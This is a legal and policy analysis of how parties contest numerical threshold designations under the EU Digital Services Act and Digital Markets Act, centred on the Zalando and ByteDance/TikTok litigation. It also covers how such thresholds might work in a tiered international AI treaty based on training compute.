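# Rebutting and Appealing Automatic Threshold Designations: EU Platform Law, Treaty Practice and a Possible AI Treaty

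## Thresholds, presumptions and the four things a designated party can contest

In April 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, counted more than 83 million monthly users on the fashion site Zalando and designated it a "very large online platform", a class that starts at 45 million. Zalando sued, arguing that only around 30 million people should count, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

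A threshold is a number set in a rule that triggers a legal consequence when crossed, and a designation is the official act that places a company, service or model in a regulated class. Several EU laws tie designation to a threshold. The threshold in the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission designated Zalando, is based on the number of users. The Digital Markets Act combines users with turnover or market value, and the AI Act uses the amount of computation used to train a model. Some treaties similarly group states, for instance by income, and give the groups different duties. Any numerical threshold will put some parties in a class that does not seem to fit them. The law then has to settle what an objecting party may argue, how much proof it needs, who decides, and which duties it must meet during the dispute.

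### Why lawmakers use numbers

Thresholds "impose order on the messy continuum of reality" and help people make decisions, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which gives the example of deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. Legislators who want to regulate the largest platforms or the most capable AI models face a similar continuum. They can set a number in advance, or they can describe the quality that worries them and let officials decide case by case which platforms or models have it.

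Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a legal command a rule when lawmakers set its content before people act, and a standard when a judge or official sets it afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

Numerical thresholds make designation fast. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 that it might fall under the Digital Markets Act, and the Commission designated it nine weeks later, on 5 September, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* recounts. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission has to establish a company's market power case by case, and its inquiry into Google's shopping service ran from 2010 to a decision in 2017. Thresholds also make planning easier, since a platform with 40 million users can tell that it is getting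 close and hire compliance staff. And they should leave less to litigate, because the parties no longer have to argue about what "large" means, though they can still dispute a count.

That last saving has been smaller than one might hope. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists court challenges to designation by Amazon, Zalando, Google Shopping and several pornography sites. A numerical threshold does not stop large companies from suing, though a vaguer test might have drawn more lawsuits or longer ones. The risk of delay explains the choice of a number better than the volume of cases does, because each company large enough to come near the threshold can afford to fight for years over a test that depends on judgement. Fixed limits are most useful where the same question comes up thousands of times, as with speeding, and very few platforms come near 45 million users in the EU.

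The drawback of a threshold is error in both directions, which Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness. A garden furniture site with 46 million users falls into the strict class, while a site with 44 million users and a serious fraud problem stays out. Drafters can reduce the error by adding criteria and exceptions. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the precision of a law as separate from its timing, so a rule written in advance can be crude or detailed. But somebody has to work out the added detail, and every company has to read it.

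Numerical thresholds also become outdated, and in AI this happens quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the largest training run to date at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. A threshold at that level would have marked the frontier in mid-2025. As developers build bigger data centres, the same threshold starts to catch ordinary models. More efficient training methods can also allow a model below the threshold to match the previous year's model above it.

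Many legislators therefore combine the two approaches. The threshold sorts all companies with little effort, and a company that it catches may then argue that the result is wrong in its case, so officials only have to judge the cases of companies that object. How well this works depends on how hard it is to win. If it is easy, every company over the threshold will try and the process will no longer be fast, but if it is almost impossible, the errors will stand. Companies that the threshold wrongly misses have no reason to complain, so the regulator needs a separate power to designate companies below it.

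### Presumption, burden and standard of proof

A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as proof of another unless the affected party shows otherwise. In many countries, courts presume that a driver who runs into the car in front was following too closely, but the driver can rebut this by showing that the other car reversed. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission similarly presumes from a company's size that businesses depend on it to reach their customers, and the company may try to show that they don't.

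An irrebuttable rule does not allow this kind of challenge. Where the voting age is eighteen, a seventeen-year-old cannot gain the vote by proving that they know more about politics than their parents. The Digital Services Act treats its threshold of 45 million users the same way. A platform can dispute the count, but it cannot avoid designation by proving that it is harmless.

The side with the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. If a kettle stops working within a year of delivery, for example, EU consumer law requires the shop to show that it was sound when the customer received it. After that period, which some countries extend, the customer must show that it was already faulty then. When no engineer can tell, the burden of proof decides who pays. The burden can also decide disputes over user counts. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of outside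 merchants, and only the outside merchants' part of the site is legally an "online platform". Because Zalando could not separate visitors who had seen those merchants' offers from those who had not, the EU's General Court allowed the Commission to count them all.

The standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be, is a separate matter. An English criminal court convicts a suspected bicycle thief only if it is sure of guilt. If the owner sues the same person for the price of the bicycle, a civil court asks whether the theft is more likely than not, so evidence that failed in the criminal court may succeed there. In TikTok's case, the General Court set a high standard, requiring ByteDance's arguments to call the presumptions into question "with a high degree of plausibility". Wolters Kluwer reports that ByteDance objected on appeal that a company asking only for a fuller inquiry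 should not need evidence that strong. The objection has some force, because a legislator can sensibly require less proof to open an inquiry than to win it, and a single high standard rules that out.

### Four grounds of contest

Suppose a country places every general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a stricter class because it presumes that such models can usually do dangerous things, and it lets developers rebut that presumption. A developer that wants its model removed from that class can contest the figure, the category, the inference or the rule.

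A designated party that contests the figure is claiming that the regulator counted wrongly. Training computation is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the training time, and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. If the regulator knows that a developer ran 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second for 90 days, and assumes that they reached 80 per cent of their peak, it will estimate about 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold. If the developer then produces logs showing that the chips reached 40 per cent, the estimate falls to about 0.62 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well under the threshold.

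A different developer accepts its count of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but points out that its model can only forecast the weather. This developer is contesting the category: the law covers general-purpose models, and the developer says its model isn't one. The answer depends on what "general-purpose" means in the statute and on what the model can do, so logs will not settle it.

A designated party can contest the inference when the figure is correct and the category fits, but the figure does not show what it is taken to show. For example, a developer's training run might use 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but go badly, producing a model that does worse on every test of dangerous ability than models trained with a tenth of the compute. The threshold is meant to indicate capability, which this model lacks. This argument is a rebuttal in the strict sense, and it is available only where the law makes the presumption rebuttable.

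Finally, a developer may concede everything about its own model but argue that the threshold itself is unlawful. For example, the statute might exempt government laboratories that train models of the same size, although the country's constitution requires equal treatment. This argument hardly depends on the facts about the developer's model, and if it succeeds, the threshold no longer applies to anyone. That is one reason to expect courts to be slow to accept it.

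The consequences of winning differ just as much in the other cases. A company that successfully contests the figure may exceed the threshold again at the next count. A company that wins on the category usually exempts every similar product, including its competitors' products. A company that successfully challenges the inference gets relief only for itself, and only while its circumstances stay the same.

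In practice, challengers combine these grounds. Zalando used three. *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules* (Kroet, 2025) describes it as the first platform to challenge its designation under the Digital Services Act. Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses Zalando’s action against its designation under DSA* quotes its complaint that the Commission "misinterpreted our user numbers" and overlooked its mainly retail business. This contested both the figure and the category, since the right number of users depended on which part of the shop the law covered. Zalando also contested the rule, arguing that it breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality (the principle that a burden should be no heavier than its purpose requires). The General Court rejected all of these arguments in September 2025. ByteDance concentrated on the inference. Its market value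 did exceed the threshold, but most of that value came from its business in Asia and, ByteDance argued, was little indication of its strength in Europe.

### Who decides in the EU

A company that disagrees with the Commission's designation can bring an action for annulment, a lawsuit asking a court to cancel an official decision because it is contrary to EU law. The General Court in Luxembourg hears the case first. If it annuls the decision, the Commission has to deal with any gap this leaves. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, within two months and ten days of receiving notice of the judgment. The appeal can only concern questions of law, so the General Court usually settles factual disputes, such as how many people visited a website. In some appeals, an Advocate General, a member of the Court of Justice who does not vote on the judgment, first publishes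 an independent opinion on how the judges should decide. The judges often follow this opinion but don't have to. Zalando's appeal to the Court of Justice was still pending in October 2026, according to Peers.

### What a tiered AI treaty would be

A tier is a group of states that bear the same obligations under a treaty. A tiered AI treaty would have at least two tiers, separated by a threshold. For example, states with little computing capacity might only have to report serious accidents, while states whose data centres exceed some total capacity would also have to admit inspectors and license large training runs. A state that crossed the threshold would face reclassification, a move from one tier to another, and might well dispute it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already separates states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all the others, but no state can now cross that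 line because it is a fixed date.

No tiered AI treaty exists, and the public diplomacy of autumn 2026 shows no sign of negotiations on one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024, but the convention does not sort its parties by any numerical measure. Scholars have gone further than governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, and *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A tiered treaty would need this kind of verification because its thresholds would be of little use if nobody could check the figures.

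In May 2024, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). The closest governments have come to a treaty mechanism was on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Such a threshold would measure the technology rather than the state, and crossing it would lead to a meeting but would not change anyone's obligations. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

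Other proposals are looser. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The report compares this idea to the UN climate convention, which lists its parties in groups with different duties, but the minister proposed no groups for AI. In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact, including incident reporting and independent checks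 on developers, but does not mention tiers. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that the compact is so far only a proposal.

Even non-binding texts are politically difficult. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, after objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). President Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as reported in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

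The US government has been more willing to deal with China directly. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments would create a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. After the two presidents met that month, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As reported, neither arrangement contains a threshold or gives the two countries different duties.

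## The rebuttal test for gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act regulates gatekeepers, large companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach their customers. It covers listed "core platform services", such as social networks, browsers and search engines. Once the Commission designates a gatekeeper, the company must follow a fixed set of rules for each service named in the decision. The Commission does not first have to show that the company has harmed competition. Ribera Martínez (2024) pointed out in *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* that the General Court's judgment on TikTok was the first to deal directly with the Act's legal standards.

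### From three thresholds to a designation

Article 3(1) of the Act defines a gatekeeper as a company with three qualities. It must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. It must provide a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, meaning the ordinary people who use the service. And its position must be entrenched and durable, or likely to become so in the near future. Article 3(2) sets a numerical threshold for each quality and presumes that a company meeting the threshold has that quality. The table compares the thresholds with ByteDance's figures from the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024).

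| Quality | Threshold | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states | Turnover below the threshold in all three years; market value above it; TikTok available in every member state |
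| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year | 125 million end users and more than 10,000 business users in 2022 |
| Entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years | Met in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

The two financial thresholds are alternatives because high turnover in the EU indicates that a company already makes money from its European users, while a high market value indicates that it could soon do so. ByteDance qualified only through its market value.

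A company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide. Under Article 3(5), the company may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that it exceptionally lacks one of the three qualities, because of the circumstances in which its service operates. The Commission then has three options:

- It can accept the arguments and not designate the service, as it did with Samsung's browser in 2023.
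- It can reject them at once and designate the company, if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions.
- It can open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether to designate the service, as it did with Apple's iMessage.

In some decisions the Commission has accepted a rebuttal without an investigation only where the arguments "clearly and comprehensively" showed that the company lacked one of the qualities of a gatekeeper. On that approach, a company needs somewhat stronger evidence to escape designation immediately than to get an investigation.

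In its notification, ByteDance argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform rather than a social network, that it had not met the three-year user threshold, and that the presumptions were wrong in its case anyway. The Commission rejected all three arguments without a market investigation. In court, ByteDance accepted the classification and the user figures but contested the presumptions and the fairness of the procedure. Accepting the classification hurt it when it argued that people hardly used TikTok "as a social network", because the judges replied that it was really attacking a classification it had chosen not to challenge.

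### Which arguments count and how strong they must be

According to the Act's preamble, the Commission should consider only arguments that "directly relate to the quantitative criteria", meaning the thresholds. The preamble excludes economic arguments about how to define the market, as well as claims that a company's conduct makes its services more efficient. ByteDance complained that the Commission had used this passage to dismiss evidence that was not numerical.

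The General Court held that such evidence is admissible. The preamble mentions only one element relevant to the third presumption, the number of years for which a company has met the user thresholds, and that is almost the same as the threshold itself. If companies could use nothing else, they could never rebut the third presumption, although the Act makes it rebuttable.

However, each argument has to address a particular presumption. ByteDance had also argued that designation would impose heavy compliance costs on a challenger and make it harder for TikTok to compete with established platforms, contrary to the law's purpose. The court allowed the Commission to disregard this as a general statement about the Act's aims. That rules out a natural complaint for a company that thinks the threshold wrongly covers it, and spares the Commission from debating the law's purpose with every company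 it designates.

The parties disagreed most about the standard of proof. ByteDance argued that it should get a market investigation if it raised doubts or offered prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless rebutted. The General Court thought this standard too low and required a "high degree of plausibility", based on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5). But it said that a company need not disprove a presumption conclusively.

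Suppose a browser preinstalled on phones has 50 million monthly users in the EU. A small survey in which some people say they open it by accident would raise a doubt about the browser's importance, but probably wouldn't meet the standard for rebuttal. Complete usage logs showing that nine in ten users close it within seconds would be much more likely to meet that standard, even if the Commission still had questions about the remaining tenth.

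### ByteDance's arguments about money

ByteDance argued that its market value, which came mostly from China, was a poor measure of its strength in Europe. It pointed out that the EU accounted for less than 5 per cent of its global revenue and that its Asian businesses were not available in the EU.

The Commission dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because the company had met the alternative threshold. The General Court held that this was an error of law. Legislators chose turnover as a sign of a company's impact on the internal market, so a low turnover, together with other evidence, could help to show that a company has only a limited presence in Europe and little prospect of earning more there. Missing the turnover threshold cannot rebut the presumption by itself, because the presumption would then in effect apply only to companies that met both thresholds.

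The court agreed with the Commission about the Chinese origin of ByteDance's value. The threshold covers the whole company because it is meant to capture financial strength, including the ability to buy innovative competitors, and money earned in China can pay for expansion in Europe. ByteDance said that its Asian businesses faced cultural and regulatory barriers in the EU. The court replied that ByteDance had to prove both that these barriers existed and that they prevented its global value from benefiting it in Europe. It had not done so, and TikTok's growth suggested the opposite. Between 2020 and 2022, TikTok's end users in the EU increased by at least half and ByteDance's EU turnover at least doubled.

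A company could still show that its turnover is low and that it cannot use its wealth in Europe, for example because its home government blocks transfers abroad. But such a company would probably struggle to attract 45 million European users.

### Rival networks, ecosystems and advertising

ByteDance relied heavily on multi-homing, the use of several competing services at the same time, to argue that TikTok was not an important gateway. By its figures, about 82 per cent of TikTok's users were also on Instagram and 77 per cent on Facebook, while only 48 per cent of Instagram's users and 38 per cent of Facebook's were on TikTok. ByteDance concluded that TikTok did not lock its users in and that businesses could reach them elsewhere.

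The Commission accepted that many people use several networks, known as multi-homing, but said that they may not use them equally. It was not surprised that most TikTok users already had Facebook and Instagram accounts, since both networks had been in Europe for years before TikTok arrived. It added that people, especially young people, spent more time on TikTok than on other networks. The General Court agreed. It noted that on every network in ByteDance's data, more than 65 per cent of users also used two others. If multi-homing were enough to rebut the presumption, almost no social network could be a gateway, although the Act expressly covers social networks. ByteDance would have needed evidence of how intensively people used each service, but had submitted none.

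ByteDance also argued that businesses did not depend on TikTok because they could reach the same people in other ways. The judges held that a service need not be the only channel. It is enough that the service is an important one and that businesses need an account to use it. This is a weak test of dependence, since practically every large social network requires an account. The outcome for a social network therefore depends mostly on its user numbers, and it is hard to see how a network with 125 million users could show that businesses do not depend on it.

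ByteDance then argued that it had no ecosystem, unlike Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Alphabet, which owns Google. An ecosystem is a group of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave and for competitors to enter. The Commission answered that a company can be a gatekeeper without an ecosystem. It added that ByteDance had one anyway, which included its video-editing app CapCut, and that TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram without an ecosystem like Meta's.

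The court treated an ecosystem as relevant but not necessary. It found that ByteDance had only asserted that it had no ecosystem, although it was best placed to list its services and explain how they fitted together. Even if ByteDance was right, the court reasoned, TikTok's rapid growth showed that it had not needed an ecosystem, and a social network becomes more useful as more people join it, whether or not its owner offers other services.

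ByteDance's last argument on this presumption was that it earned little from advertising and that few of the businesses on TikTok were very active. The Commission called this irrelevant because the Act lists online advertising as a separate core platform service. The General Court found that this was another error, because advertisers and ordinary users meet on the same app and advertising is one way businesses reach customers. Low advertising revenue could therefore in principle indicate that TikTok matters less to businesses.

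But the Commission had also rejected the argument for lack of evidence, and the court upheld that finding. Businesses can reach people on TikTok without buying advertisements, by posting videos or paying influencers, and ByteDance had provided no evidence of how important this was. Its figures on business activity covered only companies that had registered as businesses with TikTok. Registration was voluntary, and TikTok had introduced it only in 2022 and only in some member states.

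### Imitation by competitors

The third presumption concerns an entrenched and durable position. ByteDance argued that competitors had successfully attacked its position by copying TikTok's short videos, and that Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had grown quickly at TikTok's expense. It also pointed to the number of users and advertisers who had left TikTok. In its view, a company could not be a challenger and a gatekeeper at the same time.

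The Commission replied that an entrenched position does not have to be unassailable. The General Court agreed and gave little weight to the departures, because at least as many people had joined. It also held that the main question under the Act is whether companies that are not gatekeepers can compete. Meta and Alphabet are gatekeepers themselves, so their success with Reels and Shorts did not show that a smaller company could do the same. The court added that TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018, but that a challenger can become a gatekeeper.

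This reasoning fits the Act's aim of keeping markets open to newcomers. But it also means that if a company's strongest competitors are gatekeepers, losing users to them every year counts for little in a rebuttal unless the company also shows competition from smaller companies. ByteDance tried to show such competition but did so too late.

### Why the errors did not change the result

The General Court found that the Commission was wrong to call both turnover and advertising irrelevant. It also found that the Commission had read ByteDance's ecosystem argument too narrowly, treating it as only about selling advertisements. ByteDance still lost, because EU courts do not annul a decision over an error in its reasoning if the error could not have changed the outcome.

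Low turnover could help ByteDance only if its other arguments about its impact on the internal market also succeeded, and none did. The Commission's errors on advertising and ecosystems made no difference because it had given other sound reasons for rejecting those arguments.

The rule avoids sending a case back to the Commission only for it to reach the same result with better reasons. But it also makes a decision harder to overturn if the Commission gives several independent reasons for rejecting each argument, since the decision can stand even if some of them are wrong. A company has to defeat every reason that could support the result, which is difficult when it also bears the burden of proof and harder when it cannot add evidence later.

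### One chance to submit evidence

Article 3(5) allows a company to present its arguments "with its notification". Under the Commission's procedural rules, these arguments belong in an annex, where the company must specify which of the three qualities each one concerns. The General Court concluded that a company cannot bring new rebuttal arguments or evidence to court, except on a point in the Commission's decision on which the company had no opportunity to comment.

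In court, ByteDance argued that TikTok was small compared with the sector as a whole, calculating that it had only 5 to 10 per cent of the combined users of nine platforms, including YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn. Microsoft had made this kind of comparison in its notification when it successfully contested the presumption for its search engine, Bing. The judges refused to consider ByteDance's calculation because the company had not included it in its notification. They added that it would have failed anyway, since it counted video platforms such as YouTube, which belong to a different category from TikTok under the Act.

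To contest the presumption of an entrenched position, ByteDance also submitted a chart of competitors that were not gatekeepers. The court rejected the chart because, although some of the data had been in ByteDance's notification, it had been in the part about the gateway presumption. The court also noted that the chart showed only when competitors had launched their services, not how large they had become.

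The judges justified the rule by pointing to the short time the Act gives the Commission to designate gatekeepers. ByteDance cited competition and state aid cases in which companies could submit new evidence in court, but the judges held that those cases arose under different laws with less strict requirements.

In practice a company has more time to prepare than the procedure provides. ByteDance met the Commission at least four times between December 2022 and June 2023, before it notified. It knew its own user numbers and could have used those months to gather data about competitors. But it could not know which of its arguments the Commission would find weak. A Wolters Kluwer commentary on the appeal hearing considers it reasonable to think that a company with only one opportunity to submit evidence cannot foresee everything it will need.

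The evidence rule and the burden of proof seem to have hurt ByteDance more than the standard of proof did. Several of its arguments failed because the evidence was missing, late or about the wrong thing, and a slightly lower standard would not have saved them. But if raising doubts had been enough, the low turnover and the multi-homing figures together might have led to an investigation.

### The right to be heard

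The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its response before taking certain decisions listed in the Digital Markets Act. The list does not include designations that reject a rebuttal at once. But the General Court held that the right to be heard still applied, because it is a fundamental right under EU law and covers any decision that could harm the person or company concerned.

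The Commission had sent ByteDance its preliminary views on 26 July 2023. ByteDance replied a week later, and the two sides met again on 17 August. ByteDance complained that the final decision still relied on four points it had had no chance to answer, including the finding that ByteDance had an ecosystem.

The judges agreed that the Commission had infringed ByteDance's right to be heard on whether it had an ecosystem. The two sides had discussed what lacking an ecosystem would mean for ByteDance, but the Commission had never told the company that it believed one existed. To have a decision annulled on this ground, a company only has to show that it could have defended itself better and that a different result therefore cannot be entirely ruled out. ByteDance could not show this, because the Commission had assumed there was no ecosystem in its other reasons, which were sufficient on their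 own.

ByteDance also complained about the Commission's claim that people spent more time on TikTok than on other networks, for which the Commission had cited two online articles. The Commission admitted that it had not specifically heard ByteDance on this point. The court treated the claim as a supplementary reason and noted that ByteDance still did not deny it.

According to Wolters Kluwer, ByteDance repeated the complaint on appeal, telling the Court of Justice that the Commission had added five new facts from online articles and blogs after its letter to make the decision easier to defend in court. The Commission answered that a letter written so soon after the notification could not have contained its full assessment.

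The Commission has 45 working days in total, which is too short for several rounds of letters. But a company that must submit all its evidence at the start especially needs to know about facts that the Commission finds for itself. The exception for points on which a company could not comment gives some protection, but only after the designation. The Commission could protect the company earlier by sending it any new factual finding before the decision and allowing a few days for a reply.

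### The appeal to the Court of Justice

ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*. The Court of Justice's Grand Chamber, a larger panel of judges for important cases, heard the parties on 12 May 2026. It was the first gatekeeper case to reach that stage, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026).

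ByteDance argued that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). It based this on the structure of Article 3(5). The first subparagraph, which describes what a company must ultimately demonstrate, includes the word "exceptionally". The third subparagraph, on opening a market investigation, mentions only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumptions into question. ByteDance read these as two tests, an easier one for getting an investigation and a harder one for escaping designation, and said that the General Court had merged them.

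The Commission insisted that there was a single standard, and some of the judges asked whether two tests would lead to different results. A Wolters Kluwer commentator also doubts that they would, because "manifestly" already seems to require unmistakably clear evidence. Whichever subparagraph of Article 3(5) applies, a company must do more than raise a doubt.

The parties also disagreed about the third subparagraph, under which the Commission "may" open a market investigation when a company's arguments are strong enough. The Commission said that "may" left it a choice, and that it had used this freedom to accept very clear rebuttals without an investigation. ByteDance said that "may" gave the Commission a power it had to use once the conditions were met.

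In his opinion of 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. He kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and said that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate", but this did not change his conclusion. He also agreed that a company must submit all its rebuttal material with its notification. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) describes the opinion in detail.

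Biondi sided with ByteDance on the meaning of the word "may". He wrote that the Commission cannot reject a company's arguments without opening a market investigation if they meet the standard. It could presumably still accept them outright. On this reading, future companies could ask a court to annul a designation on the ground that the Commission should have investigated first. The Commission would still judge first whether the arguments were strong enough, so the benefit to companies would depend on how closely courts reviewed that judgement.

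The Court had asked Biondi to address only two parts of ByteDance's first ground of appeal, along with a request by the Commission to replace some of the General Court's reasoning. According to Schrepel, Biondi's opinion therefore does not cover three other parts of ByteDance's case. Rachieru (2026) reported in *TikTok, în conflict cu Comisia Europeană* that the judges follow about four in five opinions, and he expected a ruling in the following months. There was no news of a judgment by early December 2026.

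### Speed and the reversal of competition law

Schrepel argues that the test, as Biondi reads it, is the inverse of ordinary competition law. He compares it with Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant market position. Under Article 102, the authority must prove its case. Very large market shares count as evidence of dominance, but a company can rebut this under the normal rules of evidence. If the company submits evidence during the procedure that its conduct could not shut out competitors, the Commission must analyse it, and the company may bring further evidence to the General Court.

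Under the Digital Markets Act, the company has the burden of proof and must meet a high standard with evidence it submits at the start. The Commission can reject weaker arguments without an investigation. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the General Court's ByteDance ruling. He concludes that the standard does not come from competition law.

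"Inverse" somewhat overstates the difference in what the authority must do with a company's evidence. The Commission responded to ByteDance's arguments in its decision, and the General Court criticised the Commission where it had wrongly called them irrelevant. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi, the Commission will also have to investigate whenever a company meets the standard. The contrast is much clearer in the burden of proof and the timing of evidence.

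The reply to Schrepel is that legislators wanted the reversal. The General Court recounted that they introduced presumptions to avoid competition law's long inquiries, which begin only after the event. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance told the Court of Justice that the presumptions now catch fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched companies. The Commission answered that TikTok's explosive growth was the reason to act, because the law was meant to restrain platforms before it was too late.

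Schrepel attributes the reversal of the burden of proof to the law's design, not to a mistake in the opinion. He objects to that design, and has argued elsewhere that the Act produces the same outcomes as Article 102 with less proof. But a designation does not accuse a company of breaking the law, and nobody pays a fine merely for being a gatekeeper, so it is easier to justify putting the burden on the company, particularly when it holds most of the relevant data.

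Speed is a good reason for the presumptions and the short deadline. It is a weaker reason for keeping new evidence out of court, because the designation has already taken effect by then. ByteDance failed to have TikTok's designation suspended, so allowing new evidence would not have delayed it. A better reason is that companies might otherwise hold back their best evidence until the case reached court, and the judges would be the first to examine it. A narrower rule could prevent this while still admitting evidence that the company could not reasonably have obtained before it notified the Commission.

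## Services that escaped or lost gatekeeper status

ByteDance could not rebut the presumption that TikTok is an important gateway, but companies have rebutted that presumption for twelve other services, including ByteDance's TikTok Ads. In September 2023 the Commission immediately accepted the arguments for Samsung's browser, Gmail and Outlook. It closed its first market investigations on 12 February 2024, clearing Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services, as Pinsent Masons' *European Commission closes four Digital Markets Act investigations* reported. It later exempted services of ByteDance and X, according to LexBlog's *When the rubber hits the digital road* (2025). It also decided not to designate Apple Ads and Apple Maps, according to its own *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026). The table covers decisions up to February 2026.

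| Service | Decision | Procedure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's browser, Gmail, Outlook | 5 September 2023 | Nine weeks from notification, no investigation | Not an important gateway |
| Bing | 12 February 2024 | Investigation of just over five months | Little use compared with Google Search |
| Edge | 12 February 2024 | Investigation of just over five months | Little use compared with Chrome and Safari; no control over the browser engine |
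| iMessage, Microsoft Advertising | 12 February 2024 | Investigations of just over five months | Not an important gateway |
| TikTok Ads, X Ads | 13 May 2024 | Ten weeks from notification, no investigation | Not an important gateway |
| X (the social network) | 16 October 2024 | Investigation of five months | Not an important gateway |
| Apple Maps | 5 February 2026 | Ten weeks from notification, no investigation | Relatively low usage in the EU |
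| Apple Ads | 5 February 2026 | Ten weeks from notification, no investigation | Very limited scale in online advertising |

Successful rebuttals are fairly common, although the Act describes them as exceptional. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts 23 designated services at the end of 2025, so about one service has escaped designation for every two designated. Most of the exemptions went to companies that remained gatekeepers for other services, as Microsoft did for Windows. Only Samsung and X escaped gatekeeper status altogether.

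In all twelve cases the company showed that its service was not an important gateway. No company above the thresholds has yet persuaded the Commission that it lacks a significant impact on the internal market or an entrenched position. A company as large as Apple would struggle to deny its impact on Europe, but it may well own a service that few businesses need.

Every investigation that followed a rebuttal has ended in an exemption. The Commission opens an investigation only when the company's arguments are already strong, so this record does not show that it is lenient. But the record helps explain why ByteDance fought so hard over the evidence a company needs to get an investigation opened.

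### What persuaded the Commission about Edge and Bing

Edge, Microsoft's web browser, comes with every Windows computer and had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. But in December 2022 it accounted for only 5.8 per cent of web page views in Europe across all devices, against 59 per cent for Chrome and 22 per cent for Safari, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). The Commission gave this comparison more weight than the number of users.

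That seems right, because someone who opens Edge once to download Chrome adds as much to a monthly user count as someone who browses with it all day. Page views reflect the difference, so low page views are good evidence that a user threshold has overstated a browser's importance.

Microsoft also argued that it did not control a central part of Edge, the browser engine, which turns a website's code into the page people see. Edge uses Blink, which the open-source Chromium project manages. Microsoft had given up its own engine because website owners no longer made sure their sites worked with it, and users were leaving for Chrome and Safari. It can propose changes to Blink, but a Chromium administrator has to approve them. The Commission accepted that this limited Microsoft's control.

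The argument about Blink is less convincing than the one about usage. A shop that wants to reach customers through Edge cares much more about how many of them use it than about who maintains its engine. If Edge had 59 per cent of page views, its dependence on Blink would probably not have prevented its designation.

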